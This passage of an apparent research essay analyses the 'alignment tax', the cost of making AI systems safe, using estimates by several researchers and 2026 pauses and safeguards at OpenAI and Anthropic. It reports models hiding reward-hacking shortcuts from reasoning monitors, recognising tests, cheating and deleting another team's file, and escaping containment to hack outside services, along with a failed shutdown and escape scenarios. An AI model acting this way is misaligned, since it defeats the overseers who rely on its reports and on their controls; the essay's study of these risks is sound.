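Alignment research could remain affordable even if its tax stayed very high. In Leike's example, a 1,000% tax raises the cost of this research from 1% to only 11% of the cost of a new AI system. He added in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the tax must not grow much from one generation of systems to the next. If it rose tenfold, the same research would cost slightly more than the rest of the project. He also considered the case where researchers need to find only one lasting solution. The tax would then decide the outcome only if it made that solution cost more to find than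 people could pay in time.

### Making alignment an advantage

Developers would adopt a safety method without persuasion if it made their products better. AE Studio's best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers developed it largely to make models do what people want, and every major AI company now uses it or something similar. AE Studio argues that they do so mainly because they couldn't compete otherwise.

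Its other main example is training that rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. AE Studio credited this approach with making OpenAI's o1 models better at difficult problems and quadrupling their score on one test of resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI's later experiments seem to weaken that evidence, because a model rewarded for satisfying a monitor learned to hide its intentions.

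*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, published by AE Studio in 2025, extends the argument by comparing alignment to solar power. Solar power cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and less than $0.30 by 2025, after decades of research and public support. In many places people now choose it because it is cheap. AE Studio expects investment to do the same for alignment, and proposes grants, computing credits and government contracts for companies that use the best methods.

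The comparison is imperfect because alignment is harder to measure than electricity. A household can't tell solar electricity from coal electricity, and it can measure exactly how much it gets. A company that buys an AI system can count the programming tasks the system completes, but it can't easily measure whether the system has the right aims. Competition will therefore reward the parts of alignment that customers notice, such as following instructions, and developers may neglect the rest.

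AE Studio's ten examples of recent research show the same problem. Several of them mainly make models better at mathematics or planning, for instance by training a model to criticise wrong solutions or to combine and improve its own answers. On Christiano's tree, most of this would count as competence. Another example averages a model's parameters from before and after RLHF, which helps the model keep the abilities it had before. That is a good way to reduce the tax, but it doesn't make the tax negative. AE Studio concedes that methods like these are highly unlikely to be enough for superintelligent systems, and that more capable models may find new ways around human oversight. A reader of the post also worried that companies would claim the subsidies for ordinary product development, so AE Studio's proposals would need some way to distinguish that from alignment research.

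Both sides can be partly right, as a comment on the 2024 post shows. The average piece of alignment work may make AI more useful, even while the easiest safe system that could transform the world remains much harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. AE Studio accepted this distinction. Another commenter pointed out that RLHF trains a model to be both helpful and harmless, and that a developer could keep only the training for helpfulness. Such a model would probably do more of what customers ask, so the tax on harmlessness should be measured against it. Useful safety methods often improve AI in general, so they may also speed up the development of dangerous systems. But in AE Studio's survey of more than 100 alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that this was a reason to avoid such work.

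Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, makes a more limited case in *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023). He argues that people assume a prohibitive tax too readily, but doesn't claim that alignment usually leaves developers better off. Capability consists of many abilities, so a developer can restrict one without losing the others. Training a raw text predictor to follow instructions rules out most of what it could write, but customers prefer the trained model because much more of its output is useful to them.

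Millidge also argued that there is no market for some dangerous abilities. In one thought experiment, an AI system kills everyone to fill the universe with paperclips over billions of years. No company today needs a system that plans so far ahead, so limiting its planning to a much shorter period should cost companies almost nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* replied that each extension of a system's planning, from minutes to years, makes it more valuable. A company that gains from each extension may keep going until the system is dangerous, even if the last few extensions bring it no profit. A two-year limit might therefore be expensive for companies, even though a billion-year limit would cost them almost nothing.

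Finally, Millidge doubted that competition would penalize developers for every small tax. He expected a few cautious technology companies to dominate the market as a comfortable oligopoly, and noted that OpenAI had kept GPT-4 unreleased for months. Developers did have that slack in early 2023, but it is a less reliable source of safety now that AI is getting cheaper so quickly and companies such as Moonshot let anyone download their models. The same LessWrong comment added that a tax can matter even without competition, because every extra step is another thing a developer has to get right.

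### Why some trade-off remains

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of artificial general intelligence, argued that no design would escape a trade-off between safety and capability. He compared the trade-off to a dial that people can turn towards one or the other, and gave four examples:

- Testing a system for longer before release makes it safer, but takes time, staff and computation that could go into the next system.
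- Pausing to let people understand its plans makes it slower and rules out plans they can't follow.
- Withholding money, computers or unrestricted internet access limits the damage it can do, and also the work.
- Making it follow laws and customs very cautiously prevents some harmful actions and some good ones.

Byrnes acknowledged that some testing makes a system more capable, because developers learn what is going wrong. A company interested only in capability would therefore do some testing. His claim is about testing beyond that amount.

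An invented example shows how this fits with AE Studio's argument. Suppose a product is worth most to customers after four weeks of testing, and its value falls by the square of the number of weeks beyond that. Compared with no testing, the first four weeks have a negative tax. One extra week lowers the product's value by one point, two extra weeks by four points, and four extra weeks by 16. A developer therefore loses little by testing slightly longer than is commercially optimal, but the loss grows quickly if safety requires much more. A better testing method could move the optimum from four weeks to six, making the product both safer and more valuable, but a seventh week would still lower its value.

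AE Studio accepts that decisions like this would remain even with a negative tax. *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* makes the stronger, more general claim that for almost any goal an agent achieves safely, another agent could achieve more of it unsafely. A weaker version is true by definition. The unaligned baseline is the best design of any kind, so no safe design can outperform it. But the difference in performance could be only 0.1%, or so large that nobody would build the safe system.

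Byrnes would reject a proposal over its trade-offs only if they left the safe system unable, even with unlimited time and money, to do the research needed to make more powerful systems safe. Otherwise he wanted the tax to be as low as possible. Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, objected that a low-tax safeguard is of little use to a government that can't tell whether developers have switched it on. Byrnes agreed that outsiders should be able to check whether it is on, but thought the size of the tax would still matter because enforcement is never perfect.

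## Does a low tax today show that alignment will stay cheap?

A low alignment tax today is only weak evidence that the tax will stay low. Developers can measure the tax their safety methods impose much more easily than they can find out whether those methods give a system the right aims. Even if current methods work well, more capable systems may need far more safety work than today's models.

### Checking what the tax has bought

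Koen Holtman worried that outsiders might not be able to tell whether a safeguard was on. Developers have a harder problem, because a safeguard can be on and still not work. Suppose the programming assistant reports honestly in every test after its eight extra weeks of training. If the training has made it honest, the company has learned roughly what it takes to make the assistant honest. But if the assistant has only learned to avoid the kinds of false report that the tests catch, the company still doesn't know what that would take.

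Google found a similar problem in one of its training runs. During training, models often discover shortcuts, ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly, and they may mention these openly in their written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning itself. Words connected with shortcuts became 61% rarer, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

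The model did not cheat less overall. According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

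In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests the penalty caused the change, although the evidence comes from small experiments and the penalised run did not contribute to any released model. OpenAI's earlier work on monitoring had a similar result.

A developer who counted only the words would have thought the penalty was an excellent safety method, because it needed almost no extra computation or time and seemed to remove most of the bad behaviour. Google gave the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers have had to deal with the same problem. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists grading pressure on written reasoning among the topics of a report that Anthropic published in August 2026.

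Monitoring the reasoning is cheap only while the model reasons in writing and can't easily control what it writes. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, but that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant test didn't exist yet. New designs could also hide some of the reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. If such techniques spread, developers may have to monitor their models in a more expensive way or give up the extra performance the techniques provide.

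### Models that recognise tests

A test is also less informative if the model can tell that it is a test, because a model with bad aims could use that knowledge to pass. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reported that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This suspicion alone is not a sign of misalignment, since a model with good aims might also notice that it is being tested.

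Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has bad aims, and has a test that would expose such a model 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. Now suppose a model with bad aims detects the test 96% of the time and behaves well when it does. The test would expose it in only 3.6% of cases, and a pass would lower the chance from 10% to 9.7%.

If the developer ran 100 such tests, and the model's suspicion in each were independent of the others, the developer would have a 97% chance of exposing bad aims at least once. But the few tests that don't arouse suspicion might all be short, routine tasks in which a model with bad aims has nothing to gain by misbehaving. The developer would then need realistic tests with high stakes, which take time and money to build. The tax would rise even though the training method had not changed.

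Low rates of bad behaviour in tests are therefore encouraging but hard to interpret. The testing company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For example, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a cheating rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) cites the same tracker for rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

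Differences this large suggest that developers can greatly reduce the cheating that testers can see. However, OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), found that the model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Some of its good score could come from recognising the tests, and the score alone can't show how much.

### Safety that comes from limited ability

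In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic makes a detailed case that the risk from its models is low. It argues that they are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that it has failed to notice, but that if they did, its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The case therefore relies heavily on the models having acceptable aims. Part of the evidence for this is Anthropic's experience with earlier models, which is weaker evidence if new models differ from them in important ways. Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

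METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this case in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

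An earlier METR test gives some idea of these limits. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. In an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities.

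If a model is safe only because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its developer can't expect that safety to last as models become more capable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has bad aims, and a 0.1% chance that a model with bad aims would cause a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.02%. If a later model is capable enough to raise the second figure to 10%, the risk becomes 2%, a hundred times higher, even though the alignment method works as well as before. To return to the original risk, the developer would have to cut the chance of bad aims from 20% to 0.2%. The cost of today's methods doesn't show what that would take.

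Jurkovic and colleagues described METR's review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and gave Anthropic the right to veto publication, which the company did not use. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published the same month, that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

Even with better access, evaluators can't always show the public what they have seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help competitors. Christiano described this obstacle to inspections in 2018.

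Sometimes even the developer doesn't know that a safeguard has failed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it had not noticed the gap earlier. Yet it is usually easier to check whether a filter has blocked a dangerous answer than whether a model has good aims.

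### How much longer would an aligned project take?

Yudkowsky's 2017 claim about development time gives a reason to expect a larger tax than developers now measure. He compared two projects with access to the same ideas about AI capabilities and similar amounts of computation. A responsible project builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but staying careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other project cuts every possible corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, with no limits on its abilities. Yudkowsky claimed that the aligned project would ordinarily take at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less.

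Serial time is the calendar time needed for steps that have to follow one another, so hiring more people can't shorten it much. The rule gives the following minimum delays:

| Time taken by the project that cuts corners | Extra time for the aligned project |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months |
| 2 years | 1 year |
| 4 years | 2 years |
| 10 years | 2 years |

These delays would be too long for a developer with a six-month lead, unless the corner-cutting rival needed less than a year. They are also based on a modest standard of safety, because the responsible project might still fail almost three times in four. A project aiming for a 95% chance of success would presumably need longer.

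Yudkowsky drew most of his support from other kinds of engineering. Engineers can't repair most faults in a space probe after launch, so they check and test it far more beforehand. NASA has used several reviews and careful chains of approval to produce almost bug-free code for some projects, at about 100 times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, kept their code smaller than that of some Linux projects, and Yudkowsky guessed that approving each part added much more than 50% to the time it took. He also mentioned rockets, hospital equipment, encryption, surgery and nuclear power stations.

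In his view, systems in these fields, like advanced AI, must work in conditions that nobody can fully test in advance, withstand strong forces, or avoid a single catastrophic failure. He thought a safe project would need more parts, longer tests and slower approval of changes, and would have to reject some quick solutions that a careless project could use. He didn't claim this list was complete. More broadly, he argued that people usually underestimate the work in new software projects, especially in AI, and that some important safety idea would probably take several times the expected effort.

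Developers now do some of the extra work he predicted but have ignored other parts of his list. The table compares his list with current practice, including the safeguards in Anthropic's August 2026 report.

| Extra work that Yudkowsky expected | Current practice |
|---|---|
| Build a separate AI to inspect the main one | Common, since AI monitors check models' reasoning and actions |
| Add new parts for transparency and monitoring | Common, though much of Anthropic's monitoring happens after the model has acted |
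| Have people approve every major action | Partial, because people can't follow everything that large numbers of agents do |
| Keep the system away from the internet and outside computing providers | Partial, since developers isolate models in some tests but sell them for use online |
| Avoid very large neural networks where the system must be trustworthy | Mostly ignored, since the model is itself a very large network |
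| Let the AI improve only small parts of itself that are safe to change | Mostly ignored, because training usually adjusts the whole network |

Developers also train models for alignment and performance together. Google's description of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a 2025 reasoning model, lists instructions, people's preferences between answers and examples of tool use as parts of the same training data. Google also trained the model by reinforcement learning on reasoning and mathematics. Much of this work would be worth doing even for a company that cared only about performance, so alignment takes less extra time than if engineers had to add it afterwards.

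The available figures for time also look smaller than Yudkowsky's. His rule implies a delay of at least a year for a project that would otherwise take two, while Leike estimated nine months for OpenAI's first round of instruction training. Even a careless company would do most of this training to make its product useful, so alignment alone probably added less than nine months.

This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, which is about a much more powerful system that has to work the first time. Companies can release today's models, find their faults and correct them, because so far people have survived the mistakes. His argument implies a smaller tax under those conditions, just as an aeroplane that can land for repairs needs less checking than a space probe. The tax would rise when a system became capable enough that people might not recover from its first serious failure.

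Yudkowsky's analogies have weaknesses too. Most of them show that safety is expensive, but not that it takes longer. If a larger staff can review code in parallel, NASA's 100-fold cost per line could come with a much smaller delay. He also chose fields where safety is known to be difficult. Engineers have found cheap solutions in other fields, and the analogies don't show which kind of problem alignment is.

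AI that automates research could make his percentage more realistic without slowing safety work. Suppose a careless project takes 12 months, and a careful one adds two months for people to review the results, a delay of 17%. If AI cuts the research to three months but the review still takes two, the delay becomes 67%. Both projects finish much sooner, but a rival that skips the review gains a far larger relative advantage.

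### Problems with lasting solutions and problems that grow

In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a way to describe how a safety tax changes as a technology improves. He began with problems that have a lasting solution that takes few resources to apply. For example, engineers can use error-correcting codes to recover messages sent over noisy lines, and fire-resistant materials even in buildings much larger than those they first had in mind. Other problems keep changing along with the technology. In computer security, new systems create new ways to attack them, so defenders must keep working.

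Many problems combine lasting fixes with a continuing need for resources or work. Error-correcting codes still use a little extra capacity in every message, and a security team can permanently fix an individual flaw while new ones keep appearing.

Cotton-Barratt represented all of these cases with a function. Let C be the total investment in making a technology more capable, and S(C) the total investment in safety needed to keep a technology of that capability safe. Then:

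required safety tax = S(C) / C

If a problem has a lasting solution, S stops rising once researchers find it, and the tax falls as C grows. If S grows in proportion to C, the tax stays the same, and if S grows faster than C, the tax rises. This tax is the safety investment a technology requires, which may be much more than developers actually spend. It includes the cost of research and of applying the results, so it is broader than the performance lost in one model.

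The invented figures below illustrate why a low tax today doesn't show that the tax will stay low. Each entry gives the total safety investment a technology needs, with the tax in brackets.

| Total capability investment | Lasting solution | Proportional growth | Late peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million (1%) | $10 million (1%) | $10 million (1%) |
| $10 billion | $100 million (1%) | $100 million (1%) | $100 million (1%) |
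| $100 billion | $100 million (0.1%) | $1 billion (1%) | $200 billion (200%) |
| $1 trillion | $100 million (0.01%) | $10 billion (1%) | $250 billion (25%) |

A developer that had invested $10 billion in capability would see the same history in all three columns. It couldn't tell from its past costs whether the tax was about to fall to 0.1% or rise to 200%. To predict that, it would need some understanding of why the current methods work and whether they will still work on a more capable system.

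Cotton-Barratt expected the safety tax to peak partway through development for most dangerous technologies. A weak technology can do little harm, so it needs little safety work. A fully mature one has a steady tax, because researchers have already found everything important about making it capable or safe. At some stage in between, developers have to pay for both the remaining safety research and the continuing safeguards. But the tax might peak several times, or never rise above its final level if researchers finish the safety research early.

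He then listed four features that decide how hard it is for developers to coordinate on paying enough. He guessed that they matter in this order:

1. **The height of the peak.** If the tax never exceeds 0.1%, coordination should be fairly easy. If safety needs 1,000 times as much investment as capability, it would have to be extremely strong.
2. **How suddenly the peak arrives.** Developers have more time to adjust to a gradual rise. After a large jump in capability, almost all new work might have to go to safety for a while.
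3. **How long the peak lasts.** People may accept a large sacrifice more readily if they expect it to be temporary.
4. **The long-run level.** Competition has more time to wear down an agreement, so even a moderate permanent tax can matter.

The late-peak column shows how severe a sudden rise could be. While total capability investment grows from $10 billion to $100 billion, developers must add almost $200 billion of safety investment. More than two thirds of their new spending would go to safety, after a period in which 1% was enough. A company that had budgeted for 1% would have few trained safety researchers and little time to find more.

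The long-run level of the tax matters because unsafe projects that avoid it could grow faster and gain a larger share of resources, as Christiano argued in 2015. If a permanent 25% tax let unsafe projects grow 25% faster, their share would rise from 10% to about 38% while the safe economy grew a thousandfold. A short peak in the tax would shift resources much less, but a developer that refused to accept the tax during the peak might cause a disaster before any such shift mattered.

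The required tax also depends on how much risk people will accept. Cotton-Barratt represented this with a separate curve for each level of risk. When people understand a problem well, the curves lie close together, and a little more redundancy makes a system much safer. For AI they may lie far apart, since nobody knows how hard the problem is. A 10% tax might then leave a 1% risk if alignment is easy and a 50% risk if it is hard. Experience would narrow this range only if developers could tell whether their safety work had succeeded, which is harder when models can detect that they are being tested.

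### Where the peak might be

Cotton-Barratt guessed that the tax would peak when AI systems were mildly to moderately superintelligent. He counted only the safety needed to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, so by his definition the tax for earlier systems can be low even if they cause serious accidents or crimes.

He thought AI systems about as capable as people would have few ways to cause such a catastrophe. A system would have trouble gaining enough power of its own to become a major actor. If it escaped and tried to become a leading AI laboratory, it would need a vast amount of computation and a large organisation, and would have to hide both. It could instead try to influence research secretly from inside an existing company, but the company would control the hardware and could search for such behaviour, so the system would need much more knowledge than the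 people watching it.

He expected the tax to have fallen by the time AI became strongly superintelligent. By then, researchers, including earlier AI systems, would have worked out much of the theory and practice of supervising systems more capable than themselves. They might also know how to build systems that reliably think in safe ways and therefore need little monitoring. This part of the argument assumes that the earlier systems do honest and competent safety research. If people can't verify that, they may believe the tax has fallen when it hasn't.

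The middle period would be the most dangerous because AI could then automate some kinds of research far better than others. If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, developers have to give safety a larger share of their resources just to keep up. Suppose AI multiplies the productivity of capability research by a and of safety research by b. To keep the same ratio of useful safety work to useful capability work, developers need:

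new spending ratio = old spending ratio × a/b

If the tax is 10% and AI makes capability research 20 times as productive but safety research only four times as productive, the tax rises to 50%, even though safety research has become much more productive. If the two multipliers were reversed, the tax would fall to 2%.

Cotton-Barratt gave two reasons why capability research might be automated before safety research. Researchers can usually design better measures of capability than of safety, and a good measure makes a task easier to automate. Safety research may also need good judgement about questions that no experiment can settle yet. He expected both disadvantages to shrink as AI became strongly superintelligent.

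There is already some evidence for the first reason. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that AI agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in finding security flaws or making programs faster. They did significantly worse on other work. Capability research often involves making programs faster, and a timer can measure the result. No comparable test can show whether a model will stay honest when it has a chance to take control of something important.

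Some safety tasks also have clear measures of success, such as training a filter to block more attacks with fewer false alarms, and AI should help with these early. Researchers are trying to make other parts of the problem measurable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a mathematical framework for finding which pressures in reinforcement learning make a model's traits more or less common. A developer could use such measurements to learn why a model had begun to cheat, which would help automate the search for better training methods.

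It is less clear how far AI has automated research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research but isn't significantly speeding up the whole process. METR's November assessment finds faster progress at Anthropic and attributes most of the increase to AI. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

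Cotton-Barratt said that he wasn't very confident about where the peak would be. One reader questioned his expectation that strongly superintelligent systems would be competent at philosophy. The reader gave an aligned superintelligence only a 30–40% chance of being competent enough to avoid causing a catastrophe through bad philosophy, unless developers worked hard on this specifically. Cotton-Barratt replied that keeping later systems aligned would require only the weaker skill of reasoning well about questions that have factual answers but that nobody can test yet, such as whether a new training method will still work on a much more capable successor.

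## How much have AI developers paid on their own?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with the fullest public record, paused training or postponed releases for eleven days to about six weeks at a time. OpenAI also accepted a lasting increase of about 20% in the computation for some of its work. That increase is much larger than the 1% that Anthropic's filter adds, but the delays were far shorter than those Yudkowsky and Gan thought safety might require.

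A developer that pays the tax alone can do so in several ways:

- It can assign staff and computation to safety that could have made its models more capable.
- It can sell a weaker or more restricted product, as Moonshot did when it removed cyberattack material from its training data.
- It can release a finished model later.
- It can use up its lead time by waiting while its rivals catch up.

A decision often involves more than one of these costs. Suppose the company with the programming assistant is twelve weeks ahead of its rivals and expects sales of $20 million a week. Eight weeks of checks would postpone $160 million of sales and cut its lead to four weeks. If its lead were only six weeks, a rival would release first, and some customers might never come back.

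Anthropic gave up lead time with its first Claude model. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the model in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude followed in March 2023. Anthropic may have lost the chance to sell the first popular chatbot, though nobody knew then how large the market would be. OpenAI spent about six months testing and aligning GPT-4 before releasing it, also in March 2023.

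### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Its task was to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over those four years.

This was less than a fifth of the company's future computing power. If OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and 1,000 in 2027, the promised 20 units would have been 2% of the 2027 total. The wording also didn't specify how much the team would get each year, so OpenAI could have withheld most of the computing power until the end.

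The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20%. OpenAI hasn't published figures showing how much the team used.

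### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It examined each type of work before letting it resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

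While this work was under way, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the July attack. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires strong safeguards during the development of a model at this level, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI therefore slowed its work on Astra, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

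On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that did not yet meet the new security standard. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no sum. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

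The slowdown did not keep Astra off the market for long, since OpenAI released it no more than five weeks after the warning about it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had launched it as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and that demand was so high that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. With demand this high, OpenAI could have sold any computation it used for safety, so that computation had a high opportunity cost.

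The next pause began after an incident on 20 September. A research model was practising web searches on a stored copy of the internet when it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates web names into addresses. It used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had said staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

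OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. It dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October, but IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes an OpenAI report saying that it first stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. The pause may therefore have lasted less than eleven days for most of the models. OpenAI also abandoned the affected model's training and planned a fresh run, so it lost the computation already used to train that model.

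Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote in their November essay that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026), but they did not say how large the cost was. If AI gets 13 times cheaper each year, eleven days of lost progress are worth about 8% of a system's cost. The pause covered only OpenAI's most capable models, which makes the true figure lower, but the company also had to repeat some training, which raises it.

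The models in both incidents did things their operator didn't want, so the work of containing them counts toward the alignment tax in Christiano's sense. The precautions for Astra also guard against criminal users, and that part counts only under the looser reading of "alignment".

### Restrictions that outlast the pauses

OpenAI kept many of the new safeguards after the pauses ended. According to the August announcement, monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. Anthropic's filters have a similar design, but OpenAI is looking for a wider range of behaviour, including data theft and attempts to defeat the safeguards.

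The 20% applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. If that work used half of the company's computing power, monitoring would add 10% to the total. OpenAI also warned that the overhead varies greatly between tasks. Where the full 20% applies, it equals almost four weeks of progress at the 13-fold rate. Unlike a pause, this overhead recurs for as long as the monitoring continues.

In November the company set out its wider system in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the main restrictions:

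- OpenAI trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, behind three layers of isolation.
- Teams of its strongest models continually try to break through these barriers.
- OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models do during research and when staff use them.
- A central control system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The 35-second limit directly addresses the failure in September, when stopping the model took hours. It should add little to the tax, because it costs almost nothing until someone needs to stop the model. Offline training may reduce performance more, since a model that learns from a stored copy of the web gets less practice with the live one.

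OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those that nuclear and aviation companies prepare. If each document took two weeks and had to be ready before the run could continue, ten runs in a row would take 20 weeks longer. Documents prepared in parallel with the training would add much less time.

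OpenAI can change all of these rules itself. It was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### How Anthropic's pause promise changed

Many AI companies have published conditions under which they would stop development, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such conditions as a shared feature of the companies' safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, matched levels of capability with required safeguards. In it, Anthropic made an unusually clear promise to pause both development and release if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. That promise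 remained through version 2.2 of May 2025, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

Even the early versions had exceptions. The first allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, went further and said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

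The policy led Anthropic to accept some costs. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards, including filters. But it never had to pause scaling under the policy, so nobody learned whether it would keep its promise to do so, which was the most expensive part of the policy.

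Anthropic removed that part on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The new policy separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what the company will do alone. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

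An appendix on competitors in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now makes some costly steps depend on what rivals do. Time reported that Anthropic promised to match or surpass its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders judged both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The appendix was still in the policy in July (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

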